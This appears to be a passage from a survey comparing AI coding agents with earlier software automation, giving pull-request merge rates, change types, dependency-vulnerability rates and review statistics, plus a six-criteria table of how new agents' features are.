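| Older bots | 111,192 | 26 | 51.8% | 0.5% | 88.2% |
| Silent agents | 27,842 | 302 | 87.4% | 19.9% | 2.7% |
| Disclosed agents | 10,779 | 247 | 76.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

Agents look much more like people than like bots in the types of changes they make. Nearly nine in ten bot requests were upgrades, while agents created, extended, modified and fixed things in roughly the same mix as people. But agents' changes were about four times as large as people's. The human group may include some agent work that left no trace, which would make agents and people look more alike than they are.

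The merge rates are less informative. Bots have the lowest, but 69.6% of their refused requests had been overtaken by a newer version. Excluding such requests raises the bots' rate to about 78% and people's to about 81%. These are rough estimates because the reasons for refusal come from a trimmed sample. Silent agents have the highest rate partly because developers use them in projects that accept most requests. Within the same project, maintainers merged silent agents' requests 4 percentage points less often than people's, and disclosed agents' requests 10 points less often.

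When agents took over the bots' usual job of submitting upgrades, projects merged those from silent agents 11.6 percentage points less often than those from people. Barrak and colleagues read ten of the refused upgrades and found that automatic clean-up had closed four as stale and newer updates had replaced three, so the gap is weak evidence of the upgrades' quality.

The agents' and people's changes were similar in quality on the one measure the study tested. In 2,645 pairs of agent and human changes from the same projects, 10.4% of the agents' changes and 10.3% of the people's introduced a pattern that tends to waste computing resources or make the configuration harder to maintain.

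Other studies mostly find that projects accept agents' pull requests somewhat less often than people's. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports acceptance rates of 83.8% for agents and 91.0% for people. Acceptance also varies with the type of work. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but 64% of their fixes and 55% of their performance improvements.

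Some of the gap may arise because the fixes are labeled as a bot's work, as Repairnator's researchers feared. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares performance fixes in projects that received them from both agents and people. Someone other than the submitter approved 35% of the agents' fixes and 53% of the people's, but almost all approved fixes from both groups were merged. In the crewAI project, maintainers merged a deletion submitted under a human name, while an identical one stalled under a bot's account, either before or after. A few such cases don't prove prejudice, since a maintainer may know the person and can expect her to deal with any problems later.

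Unlike Repairnator, agents can also respond to reviewers, but they seldom had to. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 364 merged pull requests by agents and found a visible exchange of feedback and revision in only 7.7%. Most were merged with no recorded discussion.

An old bot's narrow focus is useful for choosing library versions. Dependabot's security updates check each library against a list of known vulnerabilities, while an agent picks a version as part of another task, perhaps from memory. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026), agents chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for people. The agents' bad choices were also harder to correct, because 36.8% of them needed a major upgrade, compared with 12.9% of the people's.

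### The six criteria, from compilers to agents

The table extends the earlier comparison to the tools in this section. The last row marks how new each feature of coding agents is.

| Tool | Form of the request | Range of tasks | Ability to act on the project | Checking of its own work | Length of unsupervised work | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers, from the 1950s | Exact statements | Any program the language can express | Produce a new program | Reject invalid statements | One translation | The programmer |
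| Interlisp and the Programmer's Apprentice | Commands, simplified English | Chores and known patterns | Edit a program | Notice unknown names or contradictions | One command or correction | The programmer |
| CASE | Diagrams and rules | Mostly business systems | Generate code and databases | Check diagrams | One round of generation | The development team |
| GenProg and repair bots | A failing test | Small bug fixes | Edit code; some open pull requests | Run the tests | Hours on one bug, months of monitoring | Whoever accepts the patch |
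| Dependency bots | A settings file | Version updates | Open pull requests | Rely on the project's tests | Continuous | The maintainers |
| Copilot in 2021 | Nearby code and comments | Most kinds of code, in short pieces | Insert text the programmer accepts | None | One suggestion | The programmer |
| Coding agents | Ordinary sentences | Most kinds of software work | Edit any file and run commands | Run tests and respond to failures | Up to hundreds of tool calls | Whoever accepts the change |
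| **How new in agents** | Old but much extended | Without clear precedent | Old | Old but much extended | Old but much extended | Old |

Copilot accepted plain English in 2021, and the Programmer's Apprentice accepted a restricted form of it decades earlier, so making requests in English is an old idea that has been much extended. A critic could argue that Copilot is too similar to today's agents to count as a precedent, since it also ran on a language model. If only tools from before such models counted, a request like "fix the failing test" would have no precedent.

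The range of tasks is the only feature marked as having no clear precedent. No earlier program could fix a bug, add a feature and reorganise existing code in a project it had never seen. Agents do more than put older tools behind a single prompt. A team in 2019 could have covered part of that list with a repair bot, a dependency bot and a refactoring tool, but no combination of those tools would have added a feature that nobody had programmed them to add.

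Automated tools were already acting on software projects before AI coding agents. Bots opened millions of pull requests, and Google's tools rewrote thousands of files. Calling this ability old arguably understates the change, because developers fixed in advance what those tools could do, while an agent can run any command its permissions allow, including ones its makers never thought of.

GenProg ran tests and used the results to choose its next patches, so checking is old too. Agents have extended it by reading the error and working out a cause. Someone could call that a difference in kind, since GenProg used only the number of tests passed. But judging by results, the objection that little has changed seems stronger, because an agent can still stop at a wrong patch that passes the tests.

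Long unattended runs predate AI coding agents. Repairnator ran for months, and GenProg spent up to half a day on one bug. But both repeated one routine, whereas each step in an agent's run can depend on what it found in the previous one, so agents make many more different decisions in a row. A critic could reply that running time is a fairer measure than the number of decisions, and that an agent's run on a small bug is much shorter than GenProg's.

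Responsibility still rests with whoever accepts the change, as it did with FORTRAN. The best objection is that acceptance may no longer involve much human judgement. SapFix always needed an engineer's approval, but in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 57.6% of the agents' reviewed pull requests had comments only from other agents. People may have read some of them without commenting, and the share for human-written requests was nearly as high, at 52.9%. Diffuse responsibility also predates coding agents. In *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot* (2020), a team accepted 10 of a bot's 14 pull requests, but few members felt responsible for reviewing them.
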